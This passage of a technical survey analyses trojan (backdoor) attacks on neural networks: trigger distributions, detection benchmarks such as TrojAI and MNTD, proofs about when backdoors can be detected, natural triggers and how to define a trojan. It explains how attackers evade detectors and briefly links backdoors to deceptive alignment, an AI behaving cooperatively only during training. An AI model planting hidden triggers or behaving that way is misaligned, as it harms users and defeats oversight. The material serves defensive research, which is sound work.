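A different mix of classes is enough to change the success rate. Suppose the digit trojan works on 90% of triggered images of the digit 1 and 99% of triggered images of each of the other eight non-target digits. On a balanced test set, the average is 98%. If 90% of the attacker's images are 1s, the success rate falls to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 99%, or 90.9%. Reporting a separate rate for each class lets readers calculate the average for any mix.

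When the distribution of images within a class also changes, we can only bound the difference in clean accuracy. It is at most τ if no event's probability differs by more than τ between D and D′. With τ = 0.05, a network with a clean accuracy of 99.35% on D could have as little as 94.35% on D′.

A change of distribution can also introduce kinds of input that did not occur before. For example, a faulty camera might brighten the bottom-right pixel in 2% of ordinary images. If 90% of those images are not sevens, the trojan that makes the classifier return "seven" whenever that pixel is bright will cause errors on 1.8% of all images, even without an attacker. The user may then discover the trojan by accident.

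Whether a trigger preserves the correct label also depends on D. In the linear setting of Manoj and Blum, if every clean input lies at least γ from the boundary between the classes, adding any vector shorter than γ leaves the correct labels unchanged. An input from D′ may lie closer to the boundary, so the same trigger can move it across. The attacker's target label would then be correct, and the classifier would not make an error by outputting it.

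## The trigger distribution

Most of the attacks described so far use one fixed trigger on different images, but the trigger can vary too. A researcher testing a detector needs many trojaned networks with different triggers, and an attacker may want to use a new trigger on every image. We can describe both kinds of variation with a trigger distribution Q, but they lead to different success rates.

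### One draw per network or one per input

In the digit example, let Q give each of the 512 corner blocks the same probability. If we draw once per network, we draw a block t, train a network f_t to give the target label for that block, and start again with a new block for the next network. This produces a population of trojaned networks. With S_f(t) again standing for the success rate of trigger t on network f, the population's average success rate is

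$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[S_{f_t}(t)\big].$$

If we draw once per input, there is only one network, f, and every triggered image gets a new block. Its success rate is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\; t\sim Q}\big[f(A(x,t)) = y^* \,\big|\, y \ne y^*\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[S_f(t)\big].$$

In the first formula the network changes with the trigger, so each network has to respond to only one block, while in the second the same network has to respond to nearly all of them. If every f_t returns 8 only when the corner matches its own block exactly, the population has an average success rate of 100%. But if we test any one of these networks with a new block on each image, it succeeds only when its own block comes up, which is 0.2% of the time. A network that returns 8 whenever any corner pixel is white would succeed 99.8% of the time on the same test.

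The average failure rate over Q can be low even when some triggers are weak. If a network's average is 2%, one draw in fifty could be a trigger that never works. At most a fifth of the draws can be triggers that fail 10% of the time or more, because a larger share would raise the average above 2%.

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues trained networks to respond to a new trigger on every image. They drew each pixel value of a small square patch uniformly between 0 and 1 and placed the patch at random in one of four positions. On handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Because the pixel values are continuous, the same patch almost never comes up twice, so the test triggers were all new to the network. It must have learned something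 the patches had in common, perhaps just random-looking pixels in one of four places.

The range of Q affects how well such attacks work. Salem and colleagues also used a second network, a generator, to turn random numbers into patches. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed at 100% with 8 or 16 possible patch positions, but both it and clean accuracy dropped sharply when the patch could go anywhere. On MNIST, one of their generators produced nearly the same patch whatever random numbers it received, so Q was almost limited to a single trigger. An ordinary trojan is the extreme case, in which one trigger has all the probability.

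### How researchers draw their attacks

For their 2022 competition, Mazeika and colleagues sampled one attack per network. To make a patch, they set each pixel to 0 or 1 independently at random, and they gave each attack its own patch size and position. The patches were coloured in one dataset, where they sampled the three colour channels separately, and black and white in the others. To make a blend, they sampled every value of a whole-image pattern uniformly between 0 and 1. All the attacks were all-to-one, with a random target label.

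Mazeika and colleagues trained 8,000 networks, 6,000 of them with a trojan, on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of small photographs. Of these, 3,000 were for trojan detection, and half of them were clean. Two sets of 2,000 each, all trojaned, were for recovering the target label and the position of the patch. The last 1,000, half of them clean, were digit classifiers for a final round. Q does not fully determine such a population, because the training method also matters. The team started from clean networks and kept the trojaned ones similar to them, so another group could draw the same triggers, train differently and produce networks that are easier to detect.

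Xu and colleagues sampled attacks to train MNTD, a detector that classifies networks as trojaned or clean and learns from examples of both. They called the distribution of these training attacks "jumbo". With 20% probability, the trigger covers the whole image, and the original image keeps 80% to 95% of the weight. Otherwise, the trigger is a square patch of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at a random position. A quarter of these patches are opaque, and in the rest the original image keeps 50% to 80% of the weight. The trigger's pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, and every label is equally likely to be the target. The number of poisoned examples is also random, between 5% and 50% of the dataset's size.

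Under these rules, 60% of the training attacks use partly transparent patches, although the standard test attacks use only opaque patches and whole-image blends. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean networks for each task. For MNIST, each network took about 12 seconds to train, or about 14 hours in total.

The TrojAI programme built an even larger population, which Reese and colleagues count at 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The models include 6,790 image classifiers, along with object detectors, language models, game-playing agents and malware detectors. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) reports that in the programme's early image rounds, polygon triggers varied randomly in shape, size and colour, while filter triggers came from a set of five.

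The programme also had 28,235 models left over, which were either surplus or did not meet its accuracy criteria. Rejecting networks for their accuracy changes the distribution of triggers. Suppose half the draws from Q are patches and half are blends, and every patch attack meets the criteria but only 60% of the blend attacks do. The published trojans are then 62.5% patches, and a detector's average score on them gives patches more weight than Q does.

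### Counting the possible attacks

A 3 by 3 block fits into a 28 by 28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. With 512 patterns and ten target labels, the number of specifications in the digit example is

$$512 \times 676 \times 10 = 3{,}461{,}120.$$

For a patch of k by k pixels with c possible values per pixel, the number is c^(k²) × (29 − k)² × 10. The number of pixels is in the exponent, so the total grows very quickly:

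| Patch | Patterns | Positions | Specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2, black and white | 16 | 729 | 116,640 |
| 3 by 3, black and white | 512 | 676 | 3,461,120 |
| 4 by 4, black and white | 65,536 | 625 | 409,600,000 |
| 5 by 5, black and white | 33,554,432 | 576 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 by 3, eight colours | 134,217,728 | 676 | 9.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 by 3, 256 shades of grey | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 676 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

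At 12 seconds per network, training one network for every specification with a black-and-white 3 by 3 block would take 1.3 years, and for 5 by 5 blocks more than 70,000 years. Networks in a real population also differ in more than their triggers. According to Reese and colleagues, the settings the team could control in TrojAI's image round of February 2021 allowed about 900 million different models, of which the team analysed about 300.

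Researchers often make Q uniform because it is easy to sample from and does not favour any particular trigger. This choice is not based on data about real attackers, whose triggers nobody has been able to sample. Triggers imagined or tried outside the laboratory, such as a yellow Post-it note or a pair of sunglasses, look nothing like typical draws from a uniform Q. Even a plain white square, a standard trigger in research, is extremely rare. If each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability, a 5 by 5 patch is completely white about once in 34 million draws.

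Random blend patterns are especially alike. If the 784 values of a pattern are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so about 95% of patterns have an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. They all look like grey static, and random drawing would practically never produce a picture like the Hello Kitty cartoon used by Chen and colleagues.

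"Uniform" is also ambiguous. If we first draw a patch size from 2 to 5 and then draw the pattern, a quarter of the patches are 5 by 5. If we give equal probability to every specification in the four black-and-white rows of the table, 99.8% of the patches are 5 by 5. Two studies could therefore both draw triggers uniformly and still test detectors on very different attacks.

### Knowing Q without knowing t

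A defender who knows Q knows how the attacker draws triggers, but not which trigger the attacker drew. Similarly, cryptographers usually assume that everyone knows the algorithm and only the key is secret.

How much this knowledge helps depends on Q. If the trigger is one of five known filters, the defender can apply each filter to some clean images and see whether the network's predictions change. If the trigger is a 3 by 3 block anywhere in a digit image, there are 346,112 combinations of pattern and position. If the network responds to only one of them, 1,000 random tries have a 0.3% chance of finding it.

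The defender can also study other networks with triggers from Q and look for signs they share, as MNTD does. Entrants in the competition of Mazeika and colleagues received labelled networks from the same distribution as the test networks, but not the test networks' triggers or any triggered images. A detector built this way is accurate on average over the Q it learned from. If it misses 1% of the attacks, these could be all the attacks of a type that makes up 1% of Q, and a different attacker might use only that type.

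Results are mixed on how well detectors carry over to new triggers. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on patches in shapes that were not in the jumbo distribution, such as an apple, a heart and a diagonal, most of them much larger than 5 by 5 pixels. The ROC-AUC was between 0.967 and 0.999 on MNIST and between 0.894 and 0.976 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.998 and 0.920, respectively, for the square patches MNTD was designed for. But the pixel values in the new shapes were random, as in training, so this was a fairly mild change of Q.

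MNTD also separated all-to-all trojans from clean networks almost perfectly in these tests, although every attack in the jumbo distribution has a single target. But it detected no all-to-all trojans in the later tests by Xiang and colleagues. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because a detector with a perfect ROC-AUC will still miss every trojan if its threshold is too high.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* also shows why the threshold matters. Salem and colleagues trained 50 copies of MNTD. Its average score fell from 67.08 for fixed triggers to 3.05 for random patches that changed with every image, but 49 of the 50 copies still flagged the random patches at the default threshold. Neural Cleanse and another detector, ABS, classified all the networks with changing triggers as clean. However, these networks had triggers for every label, so the experiment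 cannot separate the effect of changing the trigger from that of having many targets.

Reese and colleagues tested detectors from each of three TrojAI image rounds on the networks of the other two. One team's detectors from December 2020 did well on that round but poorly on the rounds of August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later detectors worked better on other rounds than its earlier ones had, and some from the last of the three rounds did well on two rounds and reasonably on the third. The rounds differed in more than their triggers, because the programme had trained the December 2020 networks to resist adversarial examples.

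This kind of training may matter more than the trigger. In a test in *Odyssey* (2020), a detector lost only 2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks with filter triggers it had not seen before. It did worst on the TrojAI networks from December 2020, although it also had only five images per class there. In the February 2021 round, the amount of poisoned data also shifted the best detectors' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average, while the network's architecture shifted it by only 0.5.

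Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved that a detector needs some knowledge of the attack. They considered a detector that has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples, which is more than most defenders have. It has to decide whether the data contain poisoned examples, and to be wrong with probability at most α whatever the attack. The only restriction on the attacker is that the distributions of clean and poisoned examples overlap by at most β. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector of this kind does no better than guessing against some attack. If the number of possible examples is finite, say M, the size N of the training set must be at least roughly

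$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta M \ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

For images of MNIST's size, with α = 5% and β = 1%, this comes to more than 10⁹⁴³ training examples. A detector that is also given the distribution of poisoned examples only has to choose between two known distributions, which can be easy. Someone who knows Q but not t is between these two cases. Pichler and colleagues conclude that any detector that works must rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them.

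### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, made a random trigger part of their definition of defence. They consider functions with two labels, and they let the attacker change a function in any way, without having to poison data. Let F be a set of such functions. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a data distribution D and a function f from F.
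2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from F that gives x* the other label but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets f with a new random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender has to tell which.

If no function satisfies the conditions in step 3, the attack fails, and the defender cannot lose by accepting. The set F is "ε-defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if some defense method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

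In Christiano and colleagues' game, the trigger is a complete input, so there is no insertion function, and the target is the other label. The trigger is drawn once per network from Q, which here is the data distribution D. The defender sees both the function and the suspicious input. They let the defender see the input because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the network.

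A random trigger limits the attacker. For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and every function in F returns 1 above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Let f have its threshold at 500. An attacker who could choose the trigger might choose 501, since moving the threshold up by one changes only that label. Changing the label of 800 by moving the threshold would also change the labels of 299 other numbers. With ε = 1%, an attack is possible only for the twenty numbers from 491 to 510. A random trigger is one of these only 2% of the time, so even a defender who accepts everything wins 99% of the games.

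It also matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose the inputs are the 1,024 strings of ten bits, all equally likely, and F contains one function for each string, which returns 1 for that string and 0 for all others. If the attacker could see x* first, they could choose the function for x* as f and the function for another random string as f*. In either case the defender would get the function for a random string together with an unrelated random string, and could only guess. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly labels the trigger 0, so f* must label it 1, and only the function for x* does that. The defender can then reject every input labeled 1 and lose only about one game in 1,024.

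The main theorem depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number d of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of labels. It is 1 in both examples. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can spread D evenly over d such inputs and give them random labels. Changing the label of x* alone affects a share 1/d of the data, and the new labels look just as random as the old ones.

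If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the suspicious function to label a random sample from D, learn a new function from the sample, and compare the two functions' labels for the suspicious input. If the sample has fewer than about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance that f and f* disagree on any of them is at most one in five. The defender therefore usually learns the new function from labels that match f's, even if the suspicious function is f*. The defender repeats this with other samples and takes a majority vote. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, samples of about 200,000 inputs and enough votes give a confidence of about 98.5%.

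This defence works because the trigger x* is drawn at random from D after the attacker has fixed f. A learning method can guarantee a low error rate on average over D, so it is unlikely to be wrong about x*, though it may still be wrong about a few inputs. An attacker who could choose x* would choose one of those inputs.

For neural networks, d can be very large, because it tends to grow with the number of weights. If d is a million, ε has to be far below one in a million, whereas the trojaned digit network in the earlier example lost 0.15 percentage points of accuracy. A trojan can easily meet the clean-accuracy condition and still change too many answers for the theorem to guarantee detection.

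The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time. When the defender must finish in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, Christiano and colleagues proved that a set of functions is defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn it from random examples. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree reads input bits one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the label. Suppose D is uniform and x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f*. The two trees give different labels to every input that matches x* on the bits read along both paths, which is at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 2⁻⁵⁰, a + b must be at least 50. But in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of inputs reach a depth of 20 or more. The trigger therefore almost always has a depth below 20 in f and above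 30 in f*, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for the set of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random, flips the output for x*, and uses an obfuscator to rewrite the circuit in a form that hides how it works. No efficient algorithm can then do noticeably better than guessing.

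An attacker who can only poison data has less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors in which a secret rule decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule enters training only through the examples' labels, training is an efficient way to learn it, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, a rule that depended on one secret position was successfully implanted and recovered, but a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could not be implanted or recovered. The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which the competition entrants did not have.

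Real attackers can choose a trigger that suits the network, such as a particular sticker to put on a sign, instead of accepting a random one. Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only while it appears to be in training, and they point out that the trigger need not be random in that case either. In what Xu and colleagues call the "parameter attack", the attacker computes the trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. The guarantees of the game do not apply to such a trigger, but MNTD still detected these trojans, with a ROC-AUC of 0.9999 on MNIST and 0.989 on CIFAR-10.

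## Other patterns that produce the target label

An attacker trains a digit classifier to output "eight" when the corner block is a white "x", one of 512 possible blocks. The attack-success condition covers only that block. The clean-accuracy condition rules out this response to the all-black block found in clean images, but neither condition limits how the network responds to the other 510. Many of them may also produce the target label, and a suitable pattern can do the same in a network that nobody has tampered with.

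### Specificity

To measure how strictly a trojan depends on its trigger, we can draw a different block t′ from the trigger distribution Q for each image and count how often the network gives the target label:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D,\; t'\sim Q}\big[f(A(x,t')) = y^* \,\big|\, y \ne y^*,\; t' \ne t\big].$$

A trojan has high specificity if this false-activation rate is low. Chen and colleagues did an early check of this kind by trying wrong keys on their face-recognition networks.

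Suppose the network answers "eight" whenever at least 7 of the nine corner pixels match the "x", and classifies the digit normally otherwise. One block matches all nine pixels, 9 blocks match exactly eight, and 36 match exactly seven. That makes 46 working patterns out of 512, or 9%. Without the "x" itself, the false-activation rate under a uniform Q is 45/511, or 8.8%. Stricter and looser rules give very different numbers:

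| Pixels that must match | Working patterns | Share of all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 46 | 9.0% |
| 6 | 130 | 25.4% |
| 5 | 256 | 50.0% |

All five networks have a success rate of 100% for the "x" and lose no clean accuracy, so the two conditions cannot distinguish them. A rule requiring only four matching pixels would fail, because the black corner of an ordinary image already matches the four black pixels of the "x".

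Specificity also depends on Q. The 7-of-9 network's false-activation rate is about 9% if all blocks are equally likely, but 100% if Q contains only blocks that differ from the "x" in one or two pixels. An attacker who has to photograph the trigger may want the network to accept these near matches, so that a smudge doesn't stop the attack. But accepting them also makes it easier for other people to find a working pattern. A defender who makes 1,000 random tries without knowing the position or the pattern has a 0.3% chance of success when only the "x" works, compared with 12% when 46 patterns do.

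The cross-trigger test of Nguyen and Tran, which puts one image's trigger into another, also measures specificity. The second image is chosen at random, which takes the place of a draw from Q. Their results imply that a borrowed trigger produced a false target label for at most about 12% of CIFAR-10 images and 3% of traffic signs. In about a tenth of the training examples, the image had another image's trigger and kept its correct label, so the networks had to learn to ignore borrowed triggers to keep their loss low. Nguyen and Tran trained them this way to defeat defenders who test a suspected trigger by putting it into many clean images.

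### The set of working triggers

Ordinary poisoning includes no such counterexamples, and the resulting networks also respond to patterns other than the attacker's. Qiao, Yang and Li studied this with 3 by 3 triggers on CIFAR-10 in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019). They tested 51 of the 512 black-and-white blocks, because every other block is a rotation, reflection or colour inversion of one of these. They altered 1% of the training examples and put the block in a random place in each. The triggers had an average success rate of 98.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy.

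When Qiao and colleagues repeatedly searched one of these networks for a trigger, starting from different random values, they found different triggers. These formed a continuous set, and many had a higher success rate than the attacker's own trigger. The researchers therefore modelled all the working triggers as a "valid trigger distribution", in which triggers with higher success rates are more probable. This distribution differs from Q, which an attacker chooses before training, because it depends on the finished network and even the attacker doesn't know it.

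They approximated this distribution with sets of triggers above a given success rate. Writing S_f(t) for the success rate of trigger t on network f, as before, the set for a threshold β is

$$T_\beta = \{\,t \in T : S_f(t) > \beta\,\}.$$

Raising β can only remove triggers from the set, so the set for 0.9 lies inside the set for 0.8, which lies inside the set for 0.5. In the 7-of-9 network, all three sets contain the same 46 blocks, because every block works either nearly always or nearly never. Trained networks also have triggers that work some of the time, and in the experiments the sets grew noticeably as β fell.

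A pattern can work as a trigger without resembling the original. When the original was a checkerboard, like the 3 by 3 "x", the network produced the target label for the checkerboard, its negative and some patterns in between. The negative differs from the "x" in all nine pixels, so a rule that counted matching pixels would rank it last. Perhaps the network had learned to detect the sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which are the same in both.

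This matters when removing a trojan. Qiao and colleagues retrained their networks to give the correct labels to images with a trigger. When they used a single trigger recovered from the network, the original trigger's success rate afterwards ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. When they used many triggers from the modelled distribution, it ranged from 1.2% to 5.9%. The search still identified the right target label. The triggers it found for the true target class had an average success rate above 94.3%, compared with less than 5.8% for each of the other classes.

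### After the original trigger stops working

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of trojan after a defence had neutralised the original trigger. After repair with BAN, the original triggers had success rates of 8–21%, but other patterns still produced the target label for 74.2% to 87.5% of images. After another method, NAD, the rates were 7.9% to 10.4% for the original triggers and 63.4% to 85.0% for other patterns.

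The repaired network no longer satisfies the original specification (t, A, y*), but it may still satisfy another with the same target label, such as (t′, A′, y*). A low success rate for the original trigger after a repair therefore does not establish that the unwanted behaviour has gone.

These figures call for caution because Abad and colleagues computed a separate change for each image and left the search for a single alternative trigger to future work. An adversarial attack can also often reach a chosen label without a trojan. In one of their trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary attack that used no knowledge of the trojan reached the target label for 98.2% of images while changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Without the same measurements on clean networks, we cannot tell how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the trojan.

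To address this, they favoured patterns that shift the network's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. That is better evidence than the label alone, but it isn't conclusive. They describe the trojan as a "backdoor region" in feature space, defined as everything that the last layer classifies as the target label. A clean network has such a region for every class, because it has to recognise genuine members of the class.

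### Patterns that work on clean networks

A clean network satisfies a specification whenever the trigger's success rate is high enough. This happens, for example, when the target label is "eight" and A replaces every image with a picture of an eight. Requiring that the insertion not change the correct label rules out that case, but two other kinds of pattern are harder to exclude.

One such pattern is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that causes a network to misclassify most images it is added to. The usual definition does not specify which wrong label results, but an attacker can also search for a perturbation that leads to one particular label.

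A linear classifier shows how one small change can affect every image. Let the classifier return +1 if the score w · x is positive and −1 if it is negative. The trigger adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative weight. If we ignore clipping, the score of every image rises by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 3.9. If all clean scores lie between −3 and 3, every triggered image gets the label +1, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the brightness range. This happens even though nobody has planted a trojan, because many tiny changes add up in the same direction.

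Deep networks have similar weaknesses, although they are not linear. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 downloaded, normally trained networks, including some language models, for counterparts of known trojan attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every network. In a network for ImageNet photographs, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, produced one label for 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. This natural patch was about as effective as the planted triggers in the traffic-sign networks of Gu and colleagues, which worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs. In a separate test of 20 networks, small changes to the high-frequency components of images, which looked like raindrops or ripples, led to one chosen label in 89.4% of cases on average.

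Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. The other difficult case is natural triggers, which a network learns from regularities in clean data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ImageNet classifier that predicts "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to a photograph of something else. It also cites a finding that adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to predict "deer". *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) describes statistical signals in image datasets that can behave like triggers, and distinguishes these signals from adversarial attacks on a particular model.

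The tennis ball also shows a weakness in the requirement that A preserve the correct label. A photograph of a dog with a tennis ball contains both, so whether "tennis ball" is a wrong answer depends on the dataset's labelling rules. Adding antlers to a frog meets the requirement more clearly, because the correct label is still "frog".

A natural trigger may also be a property of the whole scene. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate playing fields with schools, and an adversary who builds a football pitch on a military base to exploit this. To look for such associations, they trained a network on more than a million satellite images and compared its error rates within one class under different conditions. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between eight and nine o'clock differed from the rate at other times by far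 more than chance would explain. The analysis counted any wrong label, not one chosen by an attacker, so the hour is not a trigger in the sense of (t, A, y*). But the result shows that a feature unrelated to the correct label can change a network's behaviour without any tampering.

### False alarms in the TrojAI programme

These weaknesses complicated TrojAI, because its detectors had to decide whether each network was clean or trojaned. Reese and colleagues report that the competing teams had to build filters against false alarms, many of which came from ordinary classification errors. To find clean networks that were difficult across teams, the evaluators took each team's best detector from each of twelve rounds and counted how many teams classified each network correctly. Of the 1,730 clean networks, 126 (7%) were misjudged by at least half of the teams. The share ranged from 1% to 14%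 across rounds, which included language models and other systems as well as image classifiers.

Most of the six networks in this group, all from one round of image classifiers, had the strongest adversarial training available, which trains a network to label adversarial examples correctly. This is at odds with the programme's reason for using adversarial training, which was to make planted trojans easier to distinguish from other weaknesses. However, six networks are too few to establish a cause, and many others with strong adversarial training caused no problems.

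The evaluators also searched directly for natural triggers in the last round of image classifiers, which recognised traffic signs. Many of the planted triggers in this round were small polygons on the sign. For both clean and trojaned networks, the evaluators optimised patches of three sizes, either on the sign or in the top right corner of the image, to make the network give a consistent wrong label. Large patches usually worked on both kinds. In the background, plain black patches and random noise had no effect at any size, so the effect there depended on the optimised content and not just the presence of a patch.

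Clean and trojaned networks differed in their response to small patches on the sign, some of which had success rates above 80% in trojaned networks. When the images came from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches produced the same label as that trigger, and most resembled it, so the search had rediscovered the trojan. After the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, success rates were similar in clean and trojaned networks. No remaining small patch on a sign exceeded 80%, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural weaknesses did not seem to be distorting the programme's scores.

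That conclusion may hold for those networks and triggers, but 80% is not a general boundary between natural and planted triggers, because the patch that Tao and colleagues found in an ordinary ImageNet network worked 93.82% of the time. The comparison also doesn't explain why so many detectors misjudged the same 7% of clean networks, since it only measures how well patches work.

### Why the data do not reveal the origin of a trigger

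Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this problem has no general solution. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers. This approach follows work in statistics that assumes most of the data come from a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, and an adversary supplies the rest. The guarantees in that work depend on knowing what clean data look like. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so there is no general standard for deciding whether an altered photograph is an outlier.

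They illustrated this with a trigger that could easily occur in unpoisoned data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a photograph of something else made the network more likely to classify it as a cat. The altered training photographs were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is not obvious that a detector should reject them.

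They argue from such examples rather than from a formal proof, but a thought experiment makes the same point. Suppose two training sets are identical and contain many cats wearing hats, but an attacker pasted the hats into one set, while the cats in the other were dressed up by their owners. A detector that sees only the training set must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Examining a network trained on the set does not help, because honest training on identical data produces the same range of networks.

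A detector therefore needs assumptions, as Pichler and colleagues also concluded from their theorem about hypothesis tests. Khaddaj and colleagues describe four common ones and how each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal features, but an attacker who knows this can train against it. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which is not true of the hats. A third group assumes that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones, which can fail when the attacker keeps the correct labels. Finally, some assume that the network can learn everything it needs from features that occur in more examples than the attacker can alter, but real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

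Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as a pair of cat's ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the average score that trained networks give to the labels of images with the feature when exactly k of their training examples had it. The networks must not have trained on the images being scored. The strength of the feature is then the effect of one more example:

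$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

If adding an example with a red square raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.43, the square's strength is 0.03. Adding an example with some sky will usually make much less difference. To estimate these quantities for one simple attack, researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. A faster approximation worked well against various standard attacks.

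Their justification is that if some other feature were stronger, it would be a more effective trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This is sensible if the goal is to remove the most dangerous feature, but it doesn't provide a way to recognise a trojan, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

### Possible repairs to the definition

We could try to exclude accidental triggers by adding a third condition, such as a limit on A, a comparison with a clean network, high specificity, or a requirement about how the network was made.

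Limiting the size of the insertion excludes the picture of an eight but not universal perturbations, which are small by design. A size limit can also exclude planted triggers. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found covered 0.9% of the image, while a planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%, so any area limit that excluded the natural patch would also exclude the planted one. A strict limit would also exclude solid sunglasses and strong colour filters, both of which attackers can use.

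Tao and colleagues start with a less restrictive requirement, that people should still classify the triggered image as they did before. They express this with a function representing human judgement, but acknowledge that no such function is available and in practice replace it with a distance measured in pixels, frequencies or other features. Even the ideal version deliberately includes natural triggers. The definition covers any exploitable weakness of this kind, whether or not somebody planted it, just as a software flaw can be a vulnerability regardless of who caused it.

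**Comparing with a clean network.** The clean-accuracy condition already refers to a clean network f₀, so we could also require that the trigger seldom work on it:

$$S_{f_0}(t) \le \varepsilon_4.$$

The new requirement excludes the picture of an eight, as well as tennis balls and antlers if f₀ has learned the same associations. But it would also exclude some deliberate attacks. In the parameter attack of Xu and colleagues, the trigger may already have some effect before the attacker retrains the network. If the trigger worked on 70% of images before retraining and 99% afterwards, the network would fail the requirement for any ε₄ below 0.7.

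Some accidental triggers also meet the requirement. Suppose two honestly trained networks differ only in their random starting weights, and someone searches the first for a patch that works on it. If the patch works on 90% of images in the first network and 5% in the second, the first counts as trojaned when the second is the reference. Searching the second network instead could reverse the verdict. Adding more reference networks would not solve this, because a patch fitted to one network may fail on all the others. It would help to require that the trigger be chosen before training begins, as in the competition of Mazeika and colleagues, because no one can fit a pattern to a network that doesn't exist yet. However, a buyer who receives only the finished network cannot check when the trigger was chosen.

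Requiring a low false-activation rate excludes any insertion function that produces a picture of an eight whatever t is, but it also excludes many planted trojans. The networks that Salem and colleagues trained to respond to random patches have no specificity among those patches, because the attacker wanted every patch to work. The 7-of-9 network would fail a 5% limit, although its success rate for the intended trigger is perfect.

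Universal perturbations, by contrast, can easily pass. In the linear example, the fitted pattern raised every score by 3.9. If we choose at random whether to add or subtract 0.1 at each pixel, the change in score has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Practically no random pattern would move a score of −3 above zero, so the fitted pattern is extremely specific even though nobody planted it. Specificity is therefore useful for describing a known trojan, but it is poor evidence that somebody implanted one.

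The most direct way to fix the definition is to include the training history and call something a trojan only if someone deliberately interfered with the data, the training or the weights. This excludes universal perturbations and natural triggers in networks that nobody tampered with. Researchers already make this distinction when they call a trigger natural. For example, *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which concerns models of program code, treats a model as normally trained if its data contain no injected poisoned examples and its training follows a standard process without malicious manipulation.

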